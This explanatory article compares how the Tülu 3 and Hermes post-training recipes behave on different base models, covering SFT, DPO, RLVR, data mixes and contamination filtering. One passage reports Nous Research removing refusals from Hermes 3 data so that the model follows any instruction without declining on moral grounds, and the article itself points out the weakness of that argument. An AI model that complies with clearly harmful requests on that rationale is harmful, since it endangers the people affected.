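# One Post-Training Recipe, Several Base Models: What Tülu 3, OLMo 2 Instruct and Hermes Show

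## What are these recipes, and why run one of them on several base models?

Tülu 3 and Hermes are two published procedures for turning a raw language model into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, makes Tülu 3, and Nous Research, a company, makes Hermes. Each developer has applied its procedure to more than one raw model, producing assistants that share most of their training as assistants but started from different raw models. Comparing them is one way to find out where an assistant's habits come from, including what it refuses, how readily it takes direction, and how it sounds.

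### From base model to assistant

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, until its predictions fit a very large body of text. The result is a base model. Ai2 trained the 7-billion-parameter version of its base model OLMo 2 on 4.05 trillion tokens, according to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025). The main phase used about 3.9 trillion of those tokens, nearly all from web pages. The rest were used in mid-training, a short final phase on a more selected mix of filtered web text, academic papers, encyclopedia articles and synthetic mathematics problems.

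A base model continues text. Given the question "What are some interesting places to visit in San Francisco?", it may continue with an answer or with nine similar questions, since both are plausible. *Hermes 3 Technical Report* (Teknium, Quesnelle and Guang, 2024) describes a model that has learned to write news articles, 1990s web-page code and forum arguments, and that the average user finds hard to control. Post-training narrows this range by teaching the model to treat its input as a request and to reply as an assistant. The model usually also learns to follow a system prompt, which is a standing instruction placed before the conversation, such as to answer everything in pirate speak.

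Post-training uses far less text than pretraining. The Hermes 3 dataset holds about 390 million tokens, roughly a ten-thousandth of what OLMo 2 7B was trained on. This is a reason to expect the base model to matter a good deal, but post-training comes last and aims directly at behaviour. The two stages also overlap slightly, since the pool of text for OLMo 2's mid-training includes 17 billion tokens of FLAN, a collection of tasks phrased as instructions, and Tülu 3 draws on FLAN as well.

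### What SFT, DPO and RLVR each do

Supervised finetuning (SFT) trains the model on prompts paired with example answers, which it learns to imitate. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) uses many prompts with a condition that a program can check. For example, a prompt might ask for a history of the bicycle in exactly three paragraphs, and the paired answer would be a three-paragraph history. Training raises the probability of each token of that answer, given the prompt and the answer's earlier tokens. Only answer tokens count towards the training objective; in Hermes 3, there are 270 million of them. In Tülu 3, the answers come from people or from strong models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, and a model that imitates them can pick up their style as well as their content.

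Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one answer in each pair marked as better. For some pairs, Lambert and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the prompt to loosen one of its conditions, then used the answer to the rewritten prompt as the worse answer to the original. In the bicycle example, the better answer has three paragraphs, and the worse one is just as fluent but has five.

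The objective is short enough to write out. For an answer y, let ρ(y) be the logarithm of a ratio: the probability that the model now gives to y, over the probability that it gave to y before this stage began. With y⁺ for the better answer and y⁻ for the worse, DPO adjusts the model to maximise the average over all pairs of

log σ( β · [ρ(y⁺) − ρ(y⁻)] )

σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a positive constant that sets the scale. Both values of ρ start at zero. The objective depends only on the gap between them, and it rises as the better answer's ρ increases relative to the worse one's. (Tülu 3 uses a variant that divides each ρ by the length of its answer, to offset a bias towards long answers.) Because the ratio compares the model with its SFT version, DPO on a new base starts from a different reference point even when the pairs are the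 same. Some of the pairs change too, because Tülu 3 includes on-policy data, meaning answers generated by the model in training or by an earlier version of it.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) does without example answers. An item is a prompt plus a way to check the result. Take a school arithmetic problem: a baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 50 rolls; how many are left? The model writes out its working, a program picks out the last number, and the model earns a reward only if that number is 22. Lambert and colleagues set the reward at 10 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Training maximises

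average reward − β · KL

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from where they stood before this stage, and β, a separate constant from the one in DPO, sets the price of moving. The same method works for the bicycle prompt, with a program that counts paragraphs. Nothing in such a reward depends on politeness or on willingness to help, so whatever RLVR does to a model's tone is a side effect.

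Tülu 3 runs all three stages in this order. Hermes relies mainly on SFT.

### Two developers with opposed aims

Ai2 is one of only a few non-profits, academic groups and companies that publish a model's data and code along with its weights, according to Interconnects' *Gemma 3, OLMo 2 32B, and the growing potential of open-source AI*, a post from the team that built OLMo 2. Tülu 3 is open in the same way, including the checkpoints after each stage, so that others can repeat the procedure on a base model. Nous Research, an AI research company (The Decoder, *Nous Research's new Hermes 3 AI models promise high controllability*), also releases its weights, and it published the Hermes 3 dataset in July 2025.

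They differ on refusals. Ai2 trains its models to refuse some requests. About 111,000 of the 939,000 prompts in the Tülu 3 SFT data concern safety or non-compliance. These include plainly harmful requests, disguised harmful requests, and questions that a model should decline for other reasons, such as missing information. They also include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, which Lambert and colleagues found useful for reducing over-refusal.

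Teknium and colleagues at Nous Research removed refusals from the Hermes 3 data in the same round of filtering that removed badly formatted answers and empty turns. They coined the term "neutrally-aligned" for the resulting model, meaning that it follows the system prompt and the user's instructions exactly and does not decline on moral grounds. They argue that a language model has very little agency of its own, that people give it agency by building systems around it, and that guardrails should sit in those systems. "For Hermes, there is no such thing as latent thoughtcrime," they write. The obvious weakness of this argument is that anyone can download the weights and run them without a surrounding system. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses the term again.

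This contrast helps trace where behaviour comes from. The Tülu 3 recipe contains thousands of examples that could explain why a Tülu 3 model refuses. If the Hermes 3 filter worked, that recipe contains almost none, so the base model is a more likely source of a Hermes 3 model's refusals.

### Which recipe ran on which base

The table lists the main runs, with sizes in billions of parameters (B). Most dates come from the news list in Ai2's *Welcome to Open Instruct* and from Nous Research's release list.

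| Recipe | Base model (maker) | Sizes | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 8B, 70B | 22 November 2024 |
| Tülu 3 | Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 405B | 30 January 2025 |
| Tülu 3 | OLMo 2 (Ai2) | 7B, 13B | November 2024 |
| Tülu 3, SFT stage only | Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 2.5 Math (Alibaba) | 7B each | November 2024 |
| Tülu 3.1 | Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 8B | 12 February 2025 |
| Tülu 3.1 | OLMo 2 (Ai2) | 32B | 13 March 2025 |
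| Tülu 3, later version | OLMo 2 (Ai2) | 1B | 2025 |
| Hermes 3 | Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 8B, 70B, 405B | 14 August 2024 |
| Hermes 3 | Llama 3.2 (Meta) | 3B | 11 December 2024 |
| Hermes 4 | Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 70B, 405B | August 2025 |
| Hermes 4 | Qwen3 (Alibaba) | 14B | August 2025 |
| Hermes 4.3 | Seed-OSS (ByteDance) | 36B | by December 2025 |

Tülu 3.1 changes the reinforcement-learning stage. Hermes 4.3 follows the Hermes 4 recipe with a training run twice as large, according to Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3*. Older Hermes models, from 2023 and early 2024, are built on Llama 2, Yi, Mixtral and Mistral. The table omits them because they predate the Hermes 3 data. Nous Research's *Hermes Agent*, released in 2026, is separate software that shares the name.

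Lambert and colleagues used a pair of Qwen 2.5 runs to test how the choice of base model affects mathematics. The other runs can also be used to compare bases, but their developers made them for other reasons. Walsh and colleagues applied Tülu 3 to OLMo 2 to show that their new base was a good starting point for post-training. Nous Research recommends the 36B size of Hermes 4.3 for people who run models on their own machines.

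### The logic of the comparison

Let Y(b, r) be the test score of base model b after training with recipe r. The score can be anything measurable, such as accuracy in mathematics or the share of requests the model refuses. Two bases, A and B, and two recipes, 1 and 2, give four possible models, and we can calculate three quantities from their scores.

- The **base effect** under recipe r is Y(A, r) − Y(B, r): same recipe, different base.
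- The **recipe effect** on base b is Y(b, 1) − Y(b, 2): same base, different recipe.
- The **interaction** is the base effect under recipe 1 minus the base effect under recipe 2. It shows whether the difference between the bases depends on the recipe.

Suppose the test is a set of 100 borderline requests and the score is the number refused. The figures are invented.

| | Recipe 1 | Recipe 2 |
|---|---|---|
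| Base A | 80 | 30 |
| Base B | 76 | 10 |

Under recipe 1 the base effect is 80 − 76 = 4, and under recipe 2 it is 30 − 10 = 20. The interaction is therefore 4 − 20 = −16. The recipe effects give the same number, since they are 50 on base A and 66 on base B. This could happen if recipe 1 contains many examples of refusing, which hide most of the difference between the bases, while recipe 2 contains none. Because the interaction isn't zero, any statement about the base effect has to name the recipe.

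Suppose one company sells base A with recipe 1, another sells base B with recipe 2, and nobody outside has seen the other two combinations. The public knows only the two products' scores, 80 and 10. The gap of 70 could be due entirely to the recipe, if base B would also score 80 under recipe 1, or entirely to the base, if base B would score only 10 under recipe 1. The published scores are equally consistent with both explanations. People who compare two companies' finished chatbots usually face this problem, because each company generally applies its own recipe to its own base. Further testing of the same two products can't separate the effect of the recipe from that of the base.

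Even with the full square, the division of credit between base and recipe depends on which is changed first. Going from 80 to 10 by changing the base first gives 4 points to the base and 66 to the recipe. Changing the recipe first gives 20 to the base and 50 to the recipe. Both divisions are correct, and each share differs between them by 16 points, which is the interaction. A claim that a certain percentage of a model's behaviour comes from pretraining therefore depends on the order of the changes, unless the interaction is small.

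Real scores are harder to interpret. Training the same base twice with the same recipe gives slightly different results, so a base effect of a point or two may be chance. Scores near the top or bottom of a scale have little room to differ, which can make an interaction appear in the scores when the underlying behaviour has none. Bases also differ in several ways at once. Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B have different pretraining data, tokenizers (the rules for cutting text into tokens) and sizes, and Ai2 also adjusted parts of the recipe to suit the base.

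The runs in the table cover only some combinations of recipe and base model. Llama 3.1 has been trained with both Tülu 3 and Hermes 3 at 8B, 70B and 405B, so the runs show how the recipes' results differ at each size and how that difference changes with size. Coverage is incomplete for bases from different makers. OLMo 2 has been trained with Tülu 3 but not Hermes, while Qwen3 and Seed-OSS have been trained with Hermes but not Tülu 3. The effect of changing the base can therefore be measured under each recipe, but on different pairs of bases. Measuring how that effect depends on the recipe would require models that neither developer has released.

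## What does the Tülu 3 recipe do, and what was changed for OLMo 2?

Ai2 developed the Tülu 3 recipe on Llama 3.1 and then applied it to its own base model, OLMo 2. Comparing the resulting assistants shows the effect of the base model only to the extent that the recipe stayed the same. Ai2 kept some parts, had to change some to suit the new base, and changed others for other reasons.

### Collecting and cleaning the prompts

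Lambert and colleagues began with a pool of about 23 million prompts and drew the data for later stages largely from it. They reviewed public datasets by hand and picked several for variety, including WildChat (a log of real conversations with chatbots) and OpenAssistant (written by volunteers). They left out ShareGPT, a popular collection of chatbot conversations, because the users who shared them had not agreed to their use in training.

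Tülu 3 used GPT-4o to write new prompts that filled gaps in its collection. A language model that receives the same request many times tends to produce the same few kinds of problem, so each request included a different persona from a list of about 250,000. One request might ask for a coding problem that suits a machine learning researcher who works on neural networks. The method produced about 220,000 mathematics problems, 35,000 Python problems and 30,000 prompts with conditions that a program can check. GPT-4o also wrote the mathematics solutions, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the Python programs.

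A model trained on test questions will score too well on them, so Lambert and colleagues searched the training prompts for overlap with their tests. They looked for 8-grams (runs of eight tokens) shared by a test question and a training prompt. A token in the test question counts as matched if it lies inside a shared run, and the question counts as leaked if more than half of its tokens match the same training prompt. If a 40-token arithmetic problem differs from a training prompt only in one number, at position 20, the 19 tokens before it and the 20 after it still lie in shared runs, so 39 of the 40 tokens match and the problem counts as leaked. This method would miss a thorough paraphrase, but when Lambert and colleagues also tried matching by meaning, they found it hard to tell a paraphrase from a different question on the same subject.

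The Tülu 3 team treated a dataset as contaminated if it overlapped with more than 2% of the questions in any test. They dropped the dataset if the test was being held back until the end of development. If the test was used during development, they also dropped the dataset, unless doing so clearly hurt the model, in which case they removed only the matching prompts. Some overlaps were large. Before cleaning, the coding dataset Evol CodeAlpaca overlapped with 70.7% of the questions in HumanEval, a standard programming test.

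### The SFT mix and its safety part

The SFT mix for Llama 3.1 has 939,344 prompts.

| Category | Main sources | Prompts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Persona problems, NuminaMath, OpenMathInstruct 2 | 334,252 | 36% |
| Coding | Evol CodeAlpaca, persona problems | 142,275 | 15% |
| General chat | WildChat, No Robots, OpenAssistant | 116,872 | 12% |
| Safety and non-compliance | WildJailbreak, WildGuardMix, CoCoNot | 110,983 | 12% |
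| Knowledge | FLAN, SciRIFF, TableGPT | 104,982 | 11% |
| Many languages | Aya | 100,000 | 11% |
| Precise instructions | Persona prompts | 29,980 | 3% |

To set these proportions, Lambert and colleagues first trained Llama 3.1 on data from the previous recipe, Tülu 2, and noted the skills in which it lagged behind the leading models. They then built a separate mix for each skill, combined the mixes, and adjusted the result over several rounds. The proportions therefore reflect Llama 3.1's strengths and weaknesses, and a base model with different ones might have led them to a different mix.

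The Tülu 3 team kept the existing answer to a prompt if a person or a leading model had written it, and otherwise used GPT-4o to write a new one. They removed answers that mentioned a model or its developer. They also wrote answers to 24 prompts by hand and repeated each one ten times in the training mix.

CoCoNot is the smallest dataset in the safety part, with 10,983 prompts, but it covers the widest range of reasons to decline. Besides unsafe requests, it includes requests that are incomplete, that a language model cannot carry out, that have no determinate answer, or that treat the model as human. WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix each supply 50,000 prompts, a mixture of direct and disguised requests. The original answers in WildGuardMix came from a weaker model, so GPT-4o wrote replacements, which make up nearly half of the answers in the safety part and include both refusals and compliant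 replies. When Lambert and colleagues trained without the safety part, the safety score fell and most other skills stayed about the same.

Training passes through the mix twice. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, is 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the 8B model and 2 × 10⁻⁶ for the 70B model. Lambert and colleagues use these rates with an error summed over all tokens, so that every token has equal weight. Common software instead averages the error in a way that can give a short answer as much weight as a long one, and this requires a different learning rate.

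The random seed also affects scores, especially at 70B. Five 8B runs that differed only in their seed had average scores between 59.8 and 60.1, but three 70B runs ranged from 70.0 to 72.6. Lambert and colleagues kept the best run at each size, so part of the released 70B model's score is due to a favorable seed.

### Preference pairs and length-normalized DPO

To build most of the preference pairs, the recipe picks four models at random from a pool and has each answer the same prompt. The pool for Llama 3.1 has 22 outside models, ranging from the small Falcon 7B to GPT-4o and including Meta's own Llama 3.1 assistants. GPT-4o then rates each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average becomes the preferred one, and a random pick from the lower-scoring answers becomes the rejected one. GPT-4o does not rate harmlessness,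 although some of the prompts come from the safety datasets.

The preference data for the 8B model has 271,409 pairs. Of these, 19,444 are on-policy, meaning that one answer comes from the Tülu 3 SFT model. Lambert and colleagues found that including on-policy answers gave better results. The choice of judge mattered less. When they compared GPT-4o with four other judge models on 10,000 prompts, the resulting average scores were all between 56.6 and 57.3.

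Tülu 3 then applies length-normalized DPO. With |y| for the number of tokens in answer y, and the other symbols as before, training maximises the average over all pairs of

log σ( β · [ρ(y⁺)/|y⁺| − ρ(y⁻)/|y⁻|] )

In ordinary DPO, ρ adds up the changes at every token, so a long answer can have a large ρ even when the change at each token is tiny. Suppose training raises the log-probability of each token by 0.01. Then ρ is 2 for an answer of 200 tokens and 6 for one of 600, but dividing by length gives 0.01 for both. Human and machine judges tend to favour longer answers, so ordinary DPO can teach the model to write longer ones. Dividing by length also makes the values smaller, so β has to be larger. The final recipe sets β to 5, compared with 0.1 in a trial of ordinary DPO.

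Lambert and colleagues tested several methods on an early SFT model that scored 55.7 on average. Ordinary DPO lowered the score to 55.2, and length-normalized DPO raised it to 57.3. The settings mattered more than the choice of method. With β at 2 and three passes through the data, length-normalized DPO lowered the score to 46.8, more than ten points below its best result on the same data. If a developer moves the recipe to a new base without retuning it, the score could drop for reasons unrelated to the quality of the base.

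### RLVR on mathematics and checkable instructions

The last stage uses 29,946 prompts: 7,473 school arithmetic problems from the GSM8K training set, 7,500 competition problems from the MATH training set, and 14,973 instructions with checkable conditions. These conditions are of the same types as those in IFEval, a test of exact instruction-following. This stage therefore targets three benchmarks, so a gain on them is weaker evidence of general skill than a gain on other benchmarks.

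The training algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which makes an answer's tokens more likely if the reward was higher than expected and less likely if lower. A second network, the value model, provides the expected reward by estimating how much will follow from a partly written answer. Lambert and colleagues start the value model from a reward model, a network they have already trained on preference pairs to score answers. They also tried adding the reward model's scores to the reward from the program that checks answers, but the results were noisier and they dropped the idea. An answer that never reaches an end marker gets a penalty of 10.

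Ai2 saved the 8B model every 100 steps and released the version that did best on MATH and IFEval.

The recipe already varied among the Llama models. For the 70B model, Ai2 added 82,783 WildChat prompts to the preference data and left out the persona instructions, for a total of 334,302 pairs. For the 405B model, it used only the MATH problems for RLVR, because earlier stages had brought the model close to the ceiling on GSM8K and the instruction prompts had helped little in first trials. Ai2 ended the run after 75 steps because of limited computing power, while the MATH score was still rising.

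### What Ai2 changed for OLMo 2

Walsh and colleagues kept the order of the stages, GPT-4o as judge, and nearly all of the SFT data. The table compares their settings with those for Llama 3.1 8B, the Llama model closest in size to OLMo 2 7B.

| Part of the recipe | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 | Does a new base force the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | Llama 3.1's | OLMo 2's | Yes |
| SFT prompts | 939,344 | 939,104 (7B, 13B); 866,138 (1B, 32B) | No |
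| SFT learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ (7B); 5 × 10⁻⁶ (13B); 4 × 10⁻⁶ (32B) | Partly |
| Outside models in the preference pool | 22 | 19, after a check of licences | No |
| Source of on-policy answers | Llama-based SFT model | OLMo 2 SFT models | Yes |
| Preference pairs | 271,409 | About 367,000 (7B); about 378,000 (13B) | No |
| DPO learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ (7B); 8 × 10⁻⁷ (13B); 2 × 10⁻⁶ (32B) | Partly |
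| Reinforcement-learning algorithm | PPO | PPO (7B, 13B); GRPO (1B, 32B) | No |
| RLVR runs in sequence | 1 | 1 (7B, 32B); 3 (13B) | No |
| RLVR learning rate | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 4 × 10⁻⁷ (7B); 3 × 10⁻⁷ (13B); 5 × 10⁻⁷ (32B) | Partly |
| β in RLVR | 0.05 | 0.05 or 0.07 (7B; Walsh and colleagues give both); 0.1, 0.03, then 0.1 (13B); 0.1 (32B) | Partly |

The tokenizer has to match the base model, because the base model learned to predict text split in one particular way. OLMo 2's base models split text by certain rules before turning it into tokens, but the tokenizer for the first OLMo 2 assistants mistakenly lacked those rules. Ai2 retrained the assistants and relabelled the earlier ones as previews.

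The on-policy answers must change with the base model too, so Walsh and colleagues sampled them from development versions of their own SFT models and built separate preference datasets for the 7B and 13B sizes. They also trained a new reward model for each size and used it to initialize the value model.

Learning rates are a less clear case. A developer can keep the old ones, but a rate that suits one base model may be too low or too high for another. Walsh and colleagues report that OLMo 2 needed significantly higher rates than Llama 3.1. The DPO settings fit this well. The rate for OLMo 2 32B is four times that for Llama 3.1 8B and ten times that for Llama 3.1 70B, although developers usually lower the rate as models grow.

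The evidence for SFT is more limited. Walsh and colleagues list six trial runs for the 7B model. Three used a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵ and scored between 49.59 and 49.97. A fourth used 4 × 10⁻⁶, slightly below the Llama rate, and made three passes through the data instead of two. It scored 49.76, also within that range. The two runs that averaged the error instead of summing it scored about 48.2. Whether the error was summed or averaged seems to have mattered more in these trials than the learning rate, though none used the final rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵.

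Ai2 chose to make the other changes. After the licence check, it removed seven models from the preference pool, including all three Llama assistants. It kept GPT-4o and added four models, two of them from Microsoft's Phi family. Because of the removals, the Llama version of Tülu 3 learned partly from answers by Meta's assistants but the OLMo 2 version did not, so a difference in style between the two may not come from their base models.

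OLMo 2's SFT mix for the 7B and 13B models is 240 prompts smaller than the Llama mix. The 24 prompts with handwritten answers, each repeated ten times, come to exactly 240, so Ai2 probably left these out. Walsh and colleagues also tested a larger cut, removing Aya and the multilingual part of WildChat because they had not trained OLMo 2 for multilingual tasks. The average score fell by about 0.5 points. They concluded that the mix is balanced and that removing irrelevant parts does not easily improve it.

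That conclusion rests on a small difference. The three 7B trial runs at the same rate differed by 0.4 points, so chance could account for much of the drop. The cut also removed more than a tenth of the data, and Lambert and colleagues had found that average scores rise with the amount of SFT data. The drop may therefore be due more to having fewer examples than to losing the languages. Either way, the result gave Ai2 no reason to tailor the mix to the new base, and Ai2 kept the multilingual data.

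For the 1B and 32B models, Ai2 filtered the mix down to 866,138 prompts. Walsh and colleagues removed prompts that mentioned a date cutoff, which they had linked to unwanted habits in the answers. They also had a model solve each persona math problem five times and kept only the problems where a majority of the solutions agreed. This guards against training on wrong answers, but it may also remove the hardest problems, since their solutions are more likely to disagree. They applied the same filters to the preferred answers in the 32B model's preference pairs.

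After RLVR on the full set of prompts, the 13B model scored lower on GSM8K and MATH than an earlier development version had. Walsh and colleagues therefore ran RLVR on it twice more, first on GSM8K alone and then on MATH alone, starting each run with a fresh value model. The 7B model did not get these extra runs, so the gap in mathematics between the two models is not due to size alone.

The 1B and 32B models used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which needs no value model. In GRPO, the model answers each prompt several times (16 for the 32B model), and each answer's reward is compared with the group's average. Suppose a correct answer earns 10, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 are correct. The average is 2.5, so each correct answer is 7.5 above it and each wrong one is 2.5 below, and training makes the correct ones more likely. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every reward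 equals the average and the model learns nothing from the comparison. Avoiding a value model saves memory and removes the need for a reward model, which is an advantage on any base model.

Because of these differences, even the OLMo 2 assistants do not share a single recipe. In *OLMO-DETECT*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) built a test of methods for telling whether a model has trained on a given text. They had to assemble the SFT and DPO parts of the test separately for each size of OLMo 2 because the training data differ.

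### Dolci, the successor to the Tülu 3 data

For its next base model, Olmo 3, Ai2 built a new collection of post-training data called Dolci. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes one version for Think models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, another for Instruct models, which answer directly, and a third for reinforcement learning that starts straight from the base model. The Think and Instruct models still go through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning in that order, and Ai2 still removes test questions with the 8-gram rule, now with extra steps to avoid false alarms.

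The SFT data for the 7B Think model also reuses many Tülu 3 prompts, drawn from WildChat, OpenAssistant, Aya, TableGPT and all three safety datasets. The safety datasets contribute 89,642 examples, somewhat fewer than in Tülu 3, but the mix has grown to 2.27 million examples, so their share has dropped from 12% to 4%. Most of the growth is in mathematics and code.

DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, wrote new reasoning and replies for the chat and safety prompts, and Alibaba's QwQ-32B wrote most of those for mathematics, code and precise instructions. An Olmo 3 Think model has therefore learned to refuse many of the same requests as a Tülu 3 model, but from examples written by a different model. Ettinger and colleagues filtered out reasoning that reflected Chinese political values and answers that mentioned other developers. They chose among finished SFT models based on benchmark scores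 and their own impressions of how each candidate answered a series of informal questions.

The preference stage of the Think models follows a different principle, which Ai2 calls Delta Learning. Ettinger and colleagues found that further SFT on reasoning generated by Alibaba's Qwen3 32B made their model worse, but that the same reasoning helped when they paired it with deliberately poorer answers and trained with DPO. On this view, the gap in quality between the two answers is what matters, and the better one need not be good enough to imitate. Tülu 3 did less to control that gap, since it picked the worse answer at random from the lower-rated ones.

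Reinforcement learning now covers code and general chat as well as mathematics and precise instructions. Many chat prompts have no answer that a program can verify, so rewards at this stage can directly affect a model's manner, which Tülu 3's rewards could not. Ai2 later extended the 32B Think model's reinforcement learning from 750 steps to 2,300 on the same data and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think. Its score on IFBench, a harder test of following precise instructions, rose from 47.6 to 68.1.

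## What does the Hermes recipe do, and which base models has it been run on?

Hermes needs almost no new data for each base model, whereas Tülu 3 needs some because it uses on-policy answers. Nous Research prepares a fixed set of example answers and trains each base model to imitate them, so two Hermes models built on different bases can in principle learn from the same text. But only some base models went through an extra stage, and the data changed between Hermes versions.

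### Hermes 3 on Llama 3.1

Teknium and colleagues assembled the Hermes 3 data between March and August 2024. According to Nous Research's launch post, *freedom at the frontier hermes 3*, language models wrote most of the answers. The team took some of the material from existing datasets and generated more to cover weak spots in earlier Hermes models. For this they used methods inspired by Evol-Instruct, in which a language model rewrites simple instructions into harder or more unusual ones.

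| Category | Tokens (millions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| General instructions | 236 | 60.6% |
| Expert knowledge in particular domains | 50 | 12.8% |
| Mathematics | 26 | 6.7% |
| Roleplaying | 24 | 6.1% |
| Coding | 18 | 4.5% |
| Tool use, agents and retrieval | 17 | 4.3% |
| Content generation | 12 | 3.0% |
| Steering and alignment | 10 | 2.5% |

These are shares of tokens, while the Tülu 3 figures are shares of prompts, so the two mixes can't be compared exactly. Even so, mathematics is clearly a much smaller part of Hermes 3 (7%, against 36% in Tülu 3). Hermes 3 has a category for roleplaying but none for safety. The filter that removed refusals also favoured conversations written by the strongest models. Teknium and colleagues do not explain how they identified refusals, so some may remain in the data.

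The team trained each model for up to four passes through the data. To choose the learning rate, they trained several 8B models to completion at different rates. They also used the best of these rates for the 70B model, and halved it for the 405B model, where a lower rate worked better. They packed examples into sequences of 8,192 tokens to match Llama 3.1's own training, and used spare tokens in Llama's tokenizer to mark scratchpads, plans and reflections.

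After each pass, the team tested the model on two groups of multiple-choice tests, on IFEval and on MT-Bench, a test of conversation. They rescaled each result so that the worst pass got 0 and the best got 100, then averaged the four. This gives a test on which the passes differ by 2 points as much weight as one on which they differ by 10. For the 70B model, the third pass had the highest average, 84, and the fourth got 37. But the fourth pass had the best IFEval score, 86.6 against 81.3 for the third, so the released model, which came from the third pass, follows precise instructions somewhat less well than the fourth-pass version.

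The team then tried DPO, training a LoRA adapter (a small set of added parameters) instead of the whole model. On the 8B model, scores rose from 56.4 to 58.7 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and from 66.2 to 66.7 on IFEval, but fell from 44.6 to 43.0 on BIG-Bench, a broad collection of reasoning tasks. The gains on the larger models were negligible, so Nous Research released the SFT versions. Of the three released models, only the 8B was trained with DPO, which complicates comparisons across sizes.

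Nous Research also made a 3B version of Hermes 3, built on Llama 3.2, for ordinary hardware. In February 2025 it released a preview model, built on Llama 3.1 8B, that can either answer directly or write out a long chain of reasoning first. A system prompt switches between the two modes, as Nous Research's *DeepHermes 3* explains. Nous Research's *GGUF Quantized Models* offers the same preview on a 24B Mistral model. Both modes became standard in Hermes 4.

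### How Nous Research made the Hermes 4 data

The Hermes 4 dataset has 3.5 million reasoning samples and 1.6 million others, about 19 billion tokens in all. Teknium and colleagues report that reasoning samples are on average five times as long as the others, so they make up about 92% of the tokens. The team kept a significant portion of the Hermes 3 data, but it makes up at most about 2% of the Hermes 4 tokens.

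On the model card for the 14B version, Nous Research gives about 60 billion tokens for Hermes 4 and 1.2 billion for Hermes 3. Both are roughly three times the figures in the technical reports, probably because the card's figures include every pass through the data.

Much of the new data comes from DataForge, a system that turns web text into training conversations. For most of its single-turn conversations, it works like this:

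1. It takes a passage from DCLM or FineWeb, two public collections of web text for pretraining. Nous Research has already removed passages that are too similar in meaning to others, and a language model has filtered out incomplete or badly formatted ones.
2. A model rewrites the passage as another kind of document. A Wikipedia article might become a rap song.
3. A model writes an instruction of a randomly chosen type. The instruction may include the song and ask for a rhetorical analysis of it, or it may use the song only as inspiration, for example for a programming problem.
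4. A model with a system prompt for that type of instruction writes an answer.
5. Another model grades the result against a rubric that usually covers coherence, relevance, complexity, style and tone. If the answer fails, the system revises it and tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts, and then discards the sample.

The grader always has different weights from the model that wrote the answer, because language models tend to favour their own writing. Each step is a node in a graph, defined by the input it requires and the output it guarantees. Two nodes connect whenever the output of one meets the input requirements of the other, and each sample follows a random path through the graph. To add a new kind of document, a developer only needs to define a new node.

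Hermes 4 trains on the intermediate steps as well as the finished conversations, so it also learns to write instructions and grade answers. The rubrics cover style and tone, so the graders' preferences could give Hermes 4 models a similar manner whichever base model they start from.

In areas where data is scarce, Nous Research supplements DataForge with a language model that divides a subject into smaller and smaller parts and writes prompts for each. It also uses personas to generate prompts, as Tülu 3 does. For example, the persona of a specialist in poultry disease produced a curt, misspelled request to fix a disease-tracking dashboard. DeepSeek R1 can then write the reasoning and the answer for such prompts.

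In rejection sampling, a model attempts a task several times, a program checks each attempt, and only the successful ones go into the dataset. If three of eight attempts at the baker problem reach the correct answer of 22 rolls, all three can go in, each with its own working. Tülu 3 uses similar checks in RLVR to reward the model during training, while Hermes 4 uses them to select text for the model to imitate. One weakness of the method is that an attempt with a mistake in its reasoning can still reach the right answer and pass.

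Nous Research used about a thousand programs to check model outputs, which it runs through Atropos, its reinforcement learning software. Most of these programs probably belong to InternBootcamp, a collection of about 1,000 reasoning tasks that yielded 70,000 samples. DeepHermes and larger models wrote the attempts at these tasks. Other programs check whether an answer meets a condition, such as having every third word in French, whether structured data follows a given format, or whether a request to use a tool exactly matches a reference.

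None of this depends on the base model. The main training stage is SFT alone, so Nous Research could use the same dataset for Llama and Qwen. Teknium and colleagues do not mention removing refusals from the new data, so it is less safe to assume that Hermes 4's training examples contain almost none.

### Training settings across base models

The table gives the settings for Hermes 3 and Hermes 4. Each Hermes 3 token count is the size of the dataset multiplied by the number of passes used to train the released model.

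| Model | Base | Learning rate | Tokens processed in main SFT | Further stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 3 8B | Llama 3.1 | 7 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.6 billion | DPO |
| Hermes 3 70B | Llama 3.1 | 7 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.2 billion | None |
| Hermes 3 405B | Llama 3.1 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.6 billion | None |
| Hermes 4 14B | Qwen3 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 56 billion | Length control |
| Hermes 4 70B | Llama 3.1 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 56 billion | None |
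| Hermes 4 405B | Llama 3.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 56 billion | None |

Every Hermes 4 run trains for 9,000 steps of 384 sequences, each 16,384 tokens long, for a total of 56.6 billion tokens, or about three passes through the data. The 70B and 405B models start from the same Llama bases as Hermes 3 but train on at least 35 times as many tokens, so there is much more opportunity for training to change the base model's behavior.

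The learning rate for the Qwen version is five times that of the 70B model. Smaller models usually tolerate higher rates, so size may explain the whole difference, but the base model changed too. A Llama version of Hermes 4 near 14B would help separate the effects of size and base model, but Nous Research has not released one.

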